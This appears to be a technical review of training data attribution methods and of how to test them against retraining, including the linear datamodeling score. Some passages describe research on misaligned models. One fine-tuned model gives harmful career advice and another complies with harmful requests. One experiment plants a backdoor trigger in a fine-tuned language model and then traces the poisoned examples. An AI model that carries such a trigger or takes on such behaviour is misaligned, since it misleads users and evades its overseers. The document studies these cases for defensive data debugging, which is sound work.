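# Testing Training Data Attribution by Counterfactual Prediction, and Where Influence Functions Fall Short

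## What training data attribution predicts

Training data attribution (TDA) estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour of the trained model. Most methods treat this contribution as a counterfactual, meaning how the model would have behaved without the example. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the aim as approximating the causal effect of training data on the trained model. The idea comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to neural networks. Anyone with enough computing power can check such an estimate by retraining the model without the examples in question.

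CIFAR-10 is a standard image classification dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For 300 randomly chosen test images, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make retrained networks misclassify the test image on average. For about half of the test images, they found a set of 250 or fewer, which is 0.5% of the training data. For a fifth, they found a set of fewer than 40. They then retrained networks without these sets, and the new networks did misclassify the test image for over 90% of the 300 test images. The set sizes are upper bounds, since a smaller set might have the same effect.

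### Queries, measurements and the leave-one-out effect

The cat photograph is the *query*, the test input whose model output one wants to explain. The *measurement* is a single number computed from the model's output on the query. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Another common measurement is the loss, the penalty for error that training tries to reduce. A good answer has a high margin and a low loss. An *attribution score* is the number a method gives one training example for one query.

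The simplest thing for a score to estimate is the *leave-one-out effect*, the change in the measurement when one retrains the model without a single example. Write *f*(*q*; *D*) for the measurement on query *q* of a model trained on the dataset *D*. With the sign that the rest of the text will use, the effect of example *z* is

effect of *z* on *q* = E[ *f*(*q*; *D*) ] − E[ *f*(*q*; *D* without *z*) ]

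The E stands for an average over seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, which are the network's initial parameters and the order of the training data. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different networks, with different margins on the same cat. Comparing one run with *z* to one run without it therefore cannot separate the effect of *z* from random variation between runs.

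Computing the leave-one-out effect directly takes one retraining per training example. Ilyas and colleagues trained a small network on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds on a single A100 graphics processor. At that speed, 50,000 retrainings would take almost ten days for one seed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the effect is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining, so a usable estimate needs many seeds, and each one adds another ten days. The direct approach is infeasible for a large language model, where a single training run is already a major expense and there are millions of training examples or more.

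Most methods that need less computation replace the retraining with calculus. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers. The *gradient* of the loss on an example lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training changes the parameters in small steps in the opposite direction. *Curvature* is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change. It is high across a narrow ravine and close to zero along a broad valley floor. The *Hessian* is the matrix that records the curvature of the training loss in every direction of parameter space.

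Every training example pulls on the parameters, and at the minimum of the loss these pulls cancel. Removing one example therefore moves the minimum. If the model had a single parameter, the shift would be roughly the missing pull divided by the curvature, so the same pull would move the parameter far where the loss is nearly flat and very little where it curves sharply. A method that ignores curvature would predict the same shift in both cases.

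### Families of methods

Repeated retraining stays closest to the definition. It trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits scores that reproduce the outcomes. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each query, they fitted a formula in which each training image, when present, adds a fixed amount to the margin. On subsets they had not used for fitting, the correlation between prediction and outcome was above 0.99. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, call this approach an "oracle" of sorts because it is accurate but often needs too much compute to be practical.

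Influence functions need only one trained model. They assume that training has reached the minimum of the loss, then use implicit differentiation, with gradients and the inverse of the Hessian, to work out where that minimum would move if an example counted slightly less. The calculation does not depend on how the model reached the minimum. TRAK, introduced by Park and colleagues, compresses the gradients with random projections and usually averages over several models. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a variant of the influence function.

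Unrolling drops the assumption that training ended at a minimum of the loss. It treats the whole training run as one calculation and differentiates through its steps, so the estimate can account for the learning rate, the optimiser and when an example appeared. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the plain version has to keep the parameters from every step in memory. Its method, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). MAGIC computes the exact derivative, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the full run for every query.

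Gradient similarity takes even less compute. TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient at several checkpoints and adds up the results, without using the Hessian. When the two gradients point the same way, the product is large and positive, and a training step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the query.

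Representation similarity methods ignore the training process. An example scores high if the network's internal activations on it, or its embedding from a separate model, are close to those for the query. The link between closeness and influence is an assumption, whereas a gradient method at least approximates the effect of including the example. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) draws this contrast and compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Agreement between families of methods was low and varied with the task. If two methods rank the same examples differently for the same counterfactual, at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

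### The sign of a score

Below, a positive score means including the example raises the measurement. An example with a positive score therefore supports the correct answer if the measurement is the margin, but makes the model worse on the query if it is the loss.

Papers do not share a sign convention, and several of the main ones use the reverse of the one in this report. Bae and colleagues define the leave-one-out score as the measurement after removal minus the measurement before it, so their positive scores are negative here. Sindlinger and colleagues also write the influence function for removal, and mention in a footnote that Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses both conventions, with a leave-one-out score for removing an example and an add-one-in score for adding one. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*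 (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a positive score means that the intervention raises the behaviour, so a supporting example gets a negative score when the intervention is removal.

In TracIn, a positive dot product means that the training step lowers the query's loss (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), so its scores must also change sign when loss is the measurement. By contrast, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives an example a positive score if giving it more weight increases the test loss, which agrees with the rule here. Park and colleagues use both signs in one paper. They introduce the influence function as the effect of giving an example more weight, but their formula has the sign for giving it less, and their scores for logistic regression return to the inclusion-positive form. Anyone who uses scores from published code to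 delete the "top" examples should first check which sign convention the code follows.

### Uses of an accurate prediction

The oldest use of training data attribution is debugging data. Koh and Liang examined a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will be readmitted. Its training data included four children, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many of the children in the test set. Influence functions identified the four training children, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, suggest that a person affected by a model's decision could argue for overturning it if the prediction depends on a few training examples that turn out to be mislabelled or irrelevant.

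Unlearning means removing the effect of certain data from a model that has already trained on it. Ideally, the model's outputs would then match those of a model retrained without the data. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) uses attribution to predict the retrained model's outputs, then fine-tunes the existing model towards those predictions, so errors in the attribution carry over into the model.

A newer use of attribution is to trace unwanted behaviour in language models to their training data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers to a broad set of test questions were then misaligned. They removed a fifth of the advice and retrained. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the fifth that an approximate influence function ranked highest lowered the rate to about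 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised it to almost 55%. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a similar success with a language model that had begun to comply with harmful requests during its later training. The model complied much less after retraining without the flagged data.

Other attempts have failed. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that none of the standard attribution methods it tested beat random removal on most behaviours. One behaviour was a model's habit of telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet filtering out the 10% of documents that the methods selected did not make the phrase any rarer. The methods may have selected the wrong documents, or there may have been no small set of responsible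 documents for even a perfect method to find. The second explanation is plausible because the post also found that most general assistant-like behaviours come back after training on only a narrow slice of the data. Deciding between the two requires knowing how much the behaviour should have changed and comparing that with what the method predicted.

### Why convincing examples are weak evidence

The quickest way to judge a method is to check whether the training examples it ranks highest seem related to the query. Park and colleagues call this a useful sanity check, but "subjective and unreliable". *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa et al., 2020) formalizes part of this intuition as the identical class test, which requires the training example ranked most relevant to an input classified as a cat to also be a cat. This is a reasonable requirement for explanations shown to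 users, but a weak test of counterfactual accuracy, because a method could pass by returning any cat.

The CIFAR-10 case shows that an attribution method can pick plausible-looking images and still be much less accurate than another. The images ranked highest by Ilyas and colleagues' fitted scores resemble the query, but so do the nearest images in a network's representation space, more or less by construction. Deleting 40 training images per query, chosen by the fitted scores, was enough to flip the model's predictions on a fifth of the test images. When the researchers chose images using other methods, including influence functions, TracIn and representation distance, even the best required more than 600 deletions. Someone who saw only the top few images from each method would have had little chance of guessing that the difference was fifteenfold.

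For text, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that influential examples often match the query's surface features, like wording, even when the behaviour of interest is broader, such as sycophancy. Sindlinger and colleagues add that a high score may come from another feature that occurs alongside the property under study. For image generators, *GUDA* (2026) finds that embedding similarity misses part of the effect of removing a whole group of training images, even when the groups look quite distinct.

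Paulo and colleagues also ranked the bad advice with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. Removing the fifth it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. Every example in that dataset was bad advice, so the classifier could only rank the examples by degree of harm. When half the data was good advice, filtering by WildGuard's ratings worked about as well as filtering by influence. The ratings were fairly good at separating bad advice from good, but poor at identifying which bad examples caused the misalignment.

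Park and colleagues therefore proposed grading an attribution method only on its predictions. The evaluator retrains the model on random subsets of the training data and uses the method to predict the measurement for each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual measurements.

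## Deciding which counterfactual the methods must predict

Computing a rank correlation requires a true value for each prediction, and "the influence of an example" is too vague to specify one because it can correctly describe several different quantities. Suppose the training set contains a blurry photograph of a cat, and the query shows another cat. Removing the photograph might lower the query's cat logit without changing its margin over the dog logit, because both logits fell by the same amount. Retraining from scratch without the photograph might also have a different effect from training the existing model for a few more steps without it.

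Li and colleagues argue that an influence has a definite value only after someone has fixed three things: the behaviour *B* to measure on the query, the change *P* to make to the training example, and the training process *T* that turns this change into a counterfactual model. The influence of example *k* on query *q* is then

*I*(*q*, *k*) = E[ *B*(*q*; *θ*ₖ) − *B*(*q*; *θ*) ]

where *θ* stands for the parameters of the trained model and *θ*ₖ for the parameters that *T* produces after the change to example *k*. The leave-one-out effect combines removal with full retraining (and reverses the sign). Influence functions usually combine the query's loss with an infinitesimal increase in the example's weight and a re-optimisation close to the current minimum. A dot product of two gradients at the final model corresponds to a single training step on the example.

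Two methods can therefore rank the same examples differently and both be accurate. An evaluator can call one of them wrong only by comparing it with a reference for the same counterfactual.

### Exact rankings that disagree

Li and colleagues needed a model simple enough to solve exactly, so that they could separate this kind of disagreement from approximation error. They chose logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights and trained it on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. Its training loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. They trained the model until it was so close to that point that the length of the gradient fell below 10⁻¹². Each run used 20,000 training examples, 1,000 queries and 1,000 candidate examples to rank.

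They then varied one part of the specification at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, whose loss is not convex.

| Part varied | Rankings compared | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
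| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Change | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Change | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Process | One step and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The perfect agreement between loss and soft margin follows from algebra. The soft margin *m* takes the previous section's margin (the hard margin) and replaces the highest wrong logit with a smooth combination of all the wrong logits. The usual classification loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so it falls whenever *m* rises. Since every candidate has the same starting model, both measurements must rank the candidates identically.

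This guarantee holds only when each candidate has a single counterfactual model, not when the target is an average over seeds. Suppose that removing example A gives soft margins of 0 and 4 on two seeds, while removing B gives 1.9 on both. The models without A then have a higher average margin (2 versus 1.9) but also a higher average loss (0.36 versus 0.14).

On FashionMNIST, a τ of 0.408 between the loss and logit rankings means that they order about 70% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. A logit leaves out the competing classes, so an example that raises every logit equally looks influential when measured by logit but has no effect on the loss. The results for removal and extra weight differ largely because the two changes differ in size. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 examples, as it usually is, an extra weight of 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies of the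 example. With an extra weight of 0.00001, τ was 0.980.

The largest disagreement on FashionMNIST came from the choice of training process. Re-optimisation accounts for curvature through the inverse Hessian, whereas a single gradient step ignores it, and their rankings were almost unrelated. Li and colleagues added damping of 0.01 (a small constant that keeps the inverse from becoming very large) in this comparison, so the re-optimisation response was not quite exact. But damping makes that response more like a plain gradient step, so it probably hid some of the disagreement.

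The choice of counterfactual affects how to interpret benchmark results. A gradient dot product that predicts the effect of leave-one-out retraining badly may still predict the effect of one more training step very well. However, people debugging data or working on unlearning usually don't need to know the effect of one more step.

### Loss, margin or logit

Loss is the common default measurement, but the theory doesn't require it. In the paper that introduced SOURCE, Bae and colleagues let the analyst choose the measurement, listing loss, margin and log probability as options. This choice can determine which examples a method finds.

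Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of the training responses they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, and in another 500 they kept the answer but swapped in the explanation from a different question. They scored each attribution method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.1 for a random ranking. When they measured the logit or margin of the answer token, the methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers. When they measured the loss on the explanation instead, the scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.13, barely above chance. For finding the swapped explanations, gradient similarity did better with the explanation loss, scoring 0.596 compared with 0.242 for the answer margin.

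A method can find planted errors without predicting how a retrained model will behave, but one further experiment did include retraining. The researchers planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that made the model give a chosen wrong answer in certain contexts. The trigger produced that answer on 80.9% of the relevant test prompts. After they removed the 10% of training examples that TracIn ranked highest by answer logit and retrained the model, the rate fell to 5.3%, about the same as after removing the poisoned examples themselves (5.0%).

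No measurement was best in every case. In a test on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, switching from loss to logit raised TracIn's score from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered an influence function's score from 0.535 to 0.421. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Attributing How, Not Just Which* that most methods for these models reduce the generated image to a single number, often based on the denoising loss, so quite different internal changes can look the same.

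### Removing one example or many

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) uses a small sketch to show why the effects of removing single examples may not carry over to groups. Two training points of the same class lie close together near the edge of the data. Removing either one barely moves the decision boundary, because the other holds it in place, so each has a leave-one-out effect near zero. Removing both moves the boundary a long way.

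This is a problem for attribution because most methods predict the effect of a group by adding up the scores of its members. Scores that matched both leave-one-out effects exactly would predict almost no change from removing the pair. Scores that predict group effects well may also be wrong about each member alone. Near-duplicates are common in large datasets, so an evaluator who cares about removing all the copies of a document should test such removals, and shouldn't assume that a method that does well on leave-one-out tests will predict them well.

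### Retraining from scratch or continuing from the trained weights

Retraining without an example can start from the initial parameters or from the trained ones. Starting from the trained parameters takes much less compute, and several early evaluations of influence functions used it as their ground truth. It also seems closer to what an influence function computes, since the calculation involves only the neighbourhood of the trained model. For a strongly convex loss, both starting points lead to the same minimum.

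A neural network's training loss usually has many minima. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a network has more parameters than training examples, the minimum it reaches depends on where training started. Continuing to train a network after removing an example can then give a different model from retraining from scratch without that example, even if both runs reach a minimum.

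Many networks also stop training before they reach a minimum, to save compute or to avoid overfitting. Their gradient is not zero, so further training would change them even on the full dataset. Suppose the query's loss is 0.500 when training stops. Another epoch (one pass through the data) would lower it to 0.450 on the full dataset, or to 0.451 without example *z*. Removing *z* therefore raises the loss by 0.001, but someone who compares the model before and after the epoch without *z* would conclude that the removal lowered the loss by 0.049. An additional control run, equally long but on the full dataset, would expose most of this error.

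The CIFAR-10 column above may contain an example. Removing an image and giving it extra weight should push the loss in opposite directions, so Li and colleagues aligned the signs before comparing the two effects. The aligned signs agreed for only 5% of candidates at the smaller extra weight and 11% at the larger one, whereas unrelated effects would agree about half the time. A plausible explanation is that the local re-optimisation kept improving a network that had not fully converged. This would move the loss in the same direction after either change, so the signs would almost always disagree once aligned.

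Continuing from the trained weights doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to them. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tracked the test loss while retraining models this way. The loss settled smoothly on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, but jumped sharply on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They took the jumps as a sign that the network had left the minimum it had reached. They concluded that some reported failures of influence functions may be failures of the validation procedure.

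Retraining from scratch is therefore the cleaner reference for what the model would have been without the data. It is also hard for influence functions to match, because in neural networks they approximate how the model would respond to a modified objective that keeps it near its trained state, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains. For fine-tuned language models, "from scratch" generally means from the pretrained weights, so the counterfactual covers only the fine-tuning data.

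### The average model or one particular model

If the counterfactual is retraining from scratch, it must also specify how to treat the random seed. A developer deciding which data to use in the next training run wants to know the average result across seeds, whereas someone investigating why a deployed chatbot gave a dangerous answer wants to know about that particular chatbot, not the models that other seeds would have produced.

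Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the difference precise by splitting the squared error. Let *w* describe a changed dataset, *f*(*w*) the measurement on a model trained on it with a random seed, and *g*(*w*) a method's prediction. Then

E[ (*g*(*w*) − *f*(*w*))² ] = ( *g*(*w*) − E[*f*(*w*)] )² + E[ (*f*(*w*) − E[*f*(*w*)])² ]

The left side is the expected squared error over seeds. The first term on the right is the reducible error, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome. The second is the irreducible error, which is the variance between seeds. (The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average average to zero.) If the query's loss after retraining averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a method that predicts 0.52 has a reducible error of 0.0004 and an irreducible error of 0.01. A perfect method would still have an expected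 squared error of 0.01.

For the single-model target, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initialisation, the data order and every other random choice, so the counterfactual run differs from the original only in its data. The irreducible term is then zero, and perfect prediction is possible in principle. Their method, MAGIC, comes close to perfect prediction when the fraction of data removed is small.

The single-model target is harder in the sense that a method that could predict the outcome for every seed could also predict the average, by averaging its predictions, but knowing the average doesn't reveal what any particular seed would have produced. Even with the seed fixed, the outcome may be impossible to predict in practice. Ilyas and Engstrom also require the training procedure to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many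 standard training procedures aren't smooth, so they adjust the procedure, sometimes by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point. They then can't attribute anything to the data in those early steps.

Most benchmarks use the average outcome over training seeds, which can miss effects that matter. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proposes predicting the whole distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one training point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more with one another. A ranking by average effect would put the second point lower, though someone who wanted reproducible training runs would care about it more.

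### Why removing a single example is a poor test for neural networks

Leave-one-out retraining works well as a ground truth for convex models. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST digits and found that influence functions closely predicted the changes in loss after retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues also found close agreement for logistic regression, but poor agreement for a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network.

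Measuring the effect of removing one training example from a network is hard partly because each example has very little weight. Epifano and colleagues note that removing an example changes its weight in the average loss by 1/*n*, which is about 0.0066 for Iris and 0.000016 for MNIST. The effect was just as diluted in Koh and Liang's logistic regression, but they could still measure it because every accurate solution of a convex problem is the same model. In a network, the effect must be distinguished from the variation between seeds.

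K and Søgaard measured how much leave-one-out effects depend on the initialisation and the order of the training data. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones on 1,000 MNIST images, and the letters A and B on about 800 images from a similar dataset, CoMNIST. For each of 200 test images, they computed the effect of leaving out each training image, using the same initialisation with and without it. They then repeated this with other initialisations. The correlation between the effects under one initialisation and another averaged 0.043 on MNIST and 0.008 on CoMNIST. When they changed only the data order, the correlations were 0.112 and 0.004.

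Each of those effects validly answers the single-model question, since the seed stayed the same within every comparison. Given the correlations, however, one seed's answer cannot serve as a reference for models in general. K and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over several training runs.

The number of training runs needed to detect an effect depends on its size relative to the noise. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested every pair of training and test images in two small subsets, with 150 training images from MNIST and 500 from CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks with each image and ten without, took the last five checkpoints of each, and tested whether the effect differed from zero. The p-values averaged 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give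 an average of 0.5, so noise alone might explain the CIFAR-10 result. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so these p-values are only a rough guide.

Initialisation was the larger source of noise. When the researchers fixed it and varied only the batches, the average p-value on MNIST fell to 0.025. But it rose again to 0.370 with a three-layer network instead of the two-layer one, and to 0.786 with a vision transformer. All of these models are much smaller than the ones people most want to explain.

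Retraining more models reduces the error only slowly. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating a single leave-one-out effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving the error takes four times as many. If the standard deviation between seeds is 100 times the effect, reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it.

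Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect across seeds in most of their experiments, and they recommend evaluating methods on those. But such pairs are rare, and finding them takes the repeated retraining that attribution is supposed to avoid. An evaluator also cannot identify good methods by how stable their scores are. In K and Søgaard's MNIST test, scores based on the cosine similarity between gradients had a correlation of 0.955 across different initialisations, while the effects they were supposed to estimate had a correlation of 0.043. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this kind of stability as overconfidence.

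In Bae and colleagues' tests of SOURCE, the linear datamodeling score dropped significantly when each model was retrained with only one example left out. Evaluators of neural networks therefore usually remove many examples at once, so that the combined effect may stand out from the seed noise.

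## Computing the linear datamodeling score

Bae and colleagues compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as follows:

1. Draw *M* random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the examples. This fraction is the sampling ratio, α.
2. Train *R* models on each subset, each with a different seed, and average their measurements on the query.
3. Predict a value for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its members.
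4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured values, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to their ranks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every query and average the correlations.

Write τ(*q*, *i*) for the score of example *i* on query *q*, and *f*(*q*; *S*, *r*) for the measurement on a model trained on subset *S* with seed *r*. For a single query,

predicted(*S*) = Σ τ(*q*, *i*), summed over the examples *i* in *S*

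measured(*S*) = (1/*R*) Σ *f*(*q*; *S*, *r*), summed over the *R* seeds

LDS(*q*) = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ⱼ² / ( *M*(*M*² − 1) )

where *d*ⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of subset *j*. The last line is the usual shortcut for the Spearman correlation and holds when there are no ties.

Suppose a training set has six examples, and a method scores them 4, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3. We measure the margin, and each subset contains three examples, so α is 0.5.

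| Subset | Predicted sum | Predicted rank | Retrained margin | Actual rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 7 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 4, 5} | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 4 | 4 |
| {1, 3, 6} | 2 | 3 | 1.7 | 2 | 1 |
| {2, 3, 6} | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| {4, 5, 6} | −4 | 5 | 0.3 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.70. Most of that sum comes from {1, 4, 5}, because the method ranked it second and it came fourth. Five subsets are far too few for a real test. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.70 with the true one, so random guessing would do this well about 12% of the time.

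Some evaluators add up the scores of the removed examples instead. *RL-IF* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents to their training experience, compares this sum with the change in performance after removal. The two versions are equivalent, since the six scores above sum to 3 and the scores of the removed examples therefore always sum to 3 minus the predicted sum in the table. This only reverses the order of the subsets.

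### From datamodels to a test for any method

The score is named after datamodels, formulas in which each training image in the subset adds a fixed amount, its weight, to the margin. Ilyas and colleagues fitted these weights by ordinary regression. For CIFAR-10, the input is a list of 50,000 zeros and ones recording which images are in the subset, and the output is the margin on one query. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Without the penalty, weights fitted to 300,000 networks predicted margins for new subsets less accurately than weights fitted to 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

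To test the formulas, they drew new subsets, trained 100 networks on each and compared the average margin with the prediction. Park and colleagues kept this kind of test but let the weights come from any method that assigns a number to each training example, not only from a regression. The method doesn't have to use retrained models.

Park and colleagues justify adding up the scores by noting that most attribution methods are already additive. Datamodels assume additivity. For influence functions, it follows from approximating the measurement with a first-order Taylor expansion in the weights of the training examples, where the effect of changing several weights is the sum of the separate effects.

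The LDS is also computed separately for each query, which makes it a harder test than a pooled correlation. Ilyas and colleagues pooled all their test images and subsets to get their correlation above 0.99. Some images are easy, and networks classify them with a large margin whichever half of the data they train on. A formula that predicted only which images are easy would have a high pooled correlation, but its LDS would be no better than chance, because the LDS compares different subsets on the same query.

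### The number of models to train

The test requires *M* × *R* trainings. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets throughout and varied the number of seeds.

| Task | Model | Seeds per subset | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small regression datasets | Three-layer perceptron | 100 | 10,000 |
| MNIST digits | Three-layer perceptron | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Text classification | BERT | 5 | 500 |
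| Language modelling on WikiText-2 | GPT-2 | 5 | 500 |

The experiments used as many seeds as was practical, because averaging over more seeds raised the scores of several methods. They also used smaller versions of some tasks, with about 10% of MNIST and at most 51,200 examples for text classification.

Every query and method can use the same retrained models, but a different sampling ratio requires a new set. At the 17 seconds per network that Ilyas and colleagues achieved, training the 2,000 CIFAR-10 networks would take about nine and a half hours on one graphics processor, compared with almost ten days for a single seed of leave-one-out retraining.

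Because the queries share the same models, an unlucky draw of subsets affects all the queries at once. Averaging over 2,000 queries is therefore much less informative than running 2,000 independent tests, so Bae and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling the subsets.

The number of models trained varies in other work. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 are enough in practice, because the average over queries settles quickly. *LoRIF* (2026) uses 100 random halves of the training data. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, used 400 retrainings of GPT-2 to score methods on 50 queries. *RL-IF* needed 3,200 runs, 32 for each of 100 subsets.

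### How the sampling ratio changes the task

The correct score of an example can depend on the sampling ratio α. Suppose a model classifies a query correctly if its training data contains at least one of two nearly identical photographs, and incorrectly otherwise. Adding one photograph then helps only when the other is absent, which in a large dataset happens with probability about 1 − α. Each photograph therefore raises the probability of a correct answer by about 0.9 on average when α is 0.1, but by only 0.25 when α is 0.75. In the full dataset, the leave-one-out effect of each photograph is zero because the other is still present.

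Ilyas and colleagues describe the same problem with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If α is close to 1, every subset contains many similar planes, so the margin hardly varies and no single image gets much weight, even if the planes matter a great deal as a group. A smaller α produces subsets that lack most of the group, and the fit can divide the group's effect among its members. An unusual image that depends on only a few training examples needs a larger α, because at a small α those few are nearly always missing, along with much else, and the fit may be unable to single them out.

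They fitted datamodels at four subsampling ratios, training 1.5 million CIFAR-10 networks at α = 0.1 alone. For one test image, the α = 0.1 datamodel found a set of near-duplicates that the α = 0.5 datamodel missed, while for other images the α = 0.5 datamodel found near-duplicates that the α = 0.1 datamodel missed. In a simulated regression problem with overlapping subpopulations, smaller ratios gave better predictions for large subpopulations, and larger ratios tended to work better for small ones.

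Testing at α = 0.5 may put influence functions at a disadvantage. They estimate the effect of a small change to the full dataset, where both near-identical photographs are present, but the test removes half of the data. A method could be right about small changes and still score poorly. But Bae and colleagues found that the ranking of methods usually stayed the same across ratios, so they used 0.5 for most of their tasks.

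The exception was the removal of a single example, and some arithmetic shows why all the scores drop there. Suppose the effects of *N* training examples add up exactly and have a standard deviation of *s*. Across random subsets, the standard deviation of their sum is

*s* √( α(1 − α)*N* )

For 50,000 examples and α = 0.5, this is about 112*s*, compared with about *s* when each subset leaves out a single example. Leaving out one example at a time therefore makes the differences a method must predict about 112 times smaller, while the variation between seeds stays roughly the same. Making up for this would take about 12,500 (112²) times as many seeds, or 250,000 per subset instead of 20. Without the extra seeds, even a method with perfect scores would appear to predict poorly.

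One hundred such subsets would also test only 100 of the 50,000 examples, and most examples probably have very little effect on any given query.

### Scores on the wrong scale

Multiplying every attribution score by 100 does not change the LDS. In the worked example, the predicted sums range over 11 units and the measured margins over 1.8. Someone who read the scores as changes in the margin would overestimate the effects about sixfold, and could not detect the error from the LDS.

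Adding a constant to every score does not change the LDS either, because all the subsets are the same size. For example, adding 10 to each of the six scores raises every predicted sum by 30. All six examples then appear to support the correct answer, but the LDS is still 0.70. A high LDS is therefore evidence that examples with higher scores help more than examples with lower scores, but not that examples with negative scores do harm.

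Using Pearson instead of Spearman correlation would not solve this, since Pearson is also unaffected by multiplication and added constants. In the worked example it would raise the result to 0.91, because the method ranks the best and worst subsets correctly and misorders only the three in the middle. The choice matters far less with realistic numbers of subsets. Vary and colleagues compared the two correlations in 220 settings and found differences of up to about 0.02. A squared error would penalise a wrong scale, but it would be unfair to methods such as cosine similarity, whose scores are not in units of margin or loss.

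The scale matters when deciding how much data to remove. If a model gives a wrong answer with a margin of −2, a correct ranking shows which examples to remove first, but not whether removing 50 of them will correct the answer.

### Interactions between examples

Adding up scores assumes that an example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. The two near-identical photographs break this assumption. When α is 0.5, the additive formula with the smallest squared error is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each photograph present. It predicts 0.25 with neither, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, but the true values are 0, 1 and 1.

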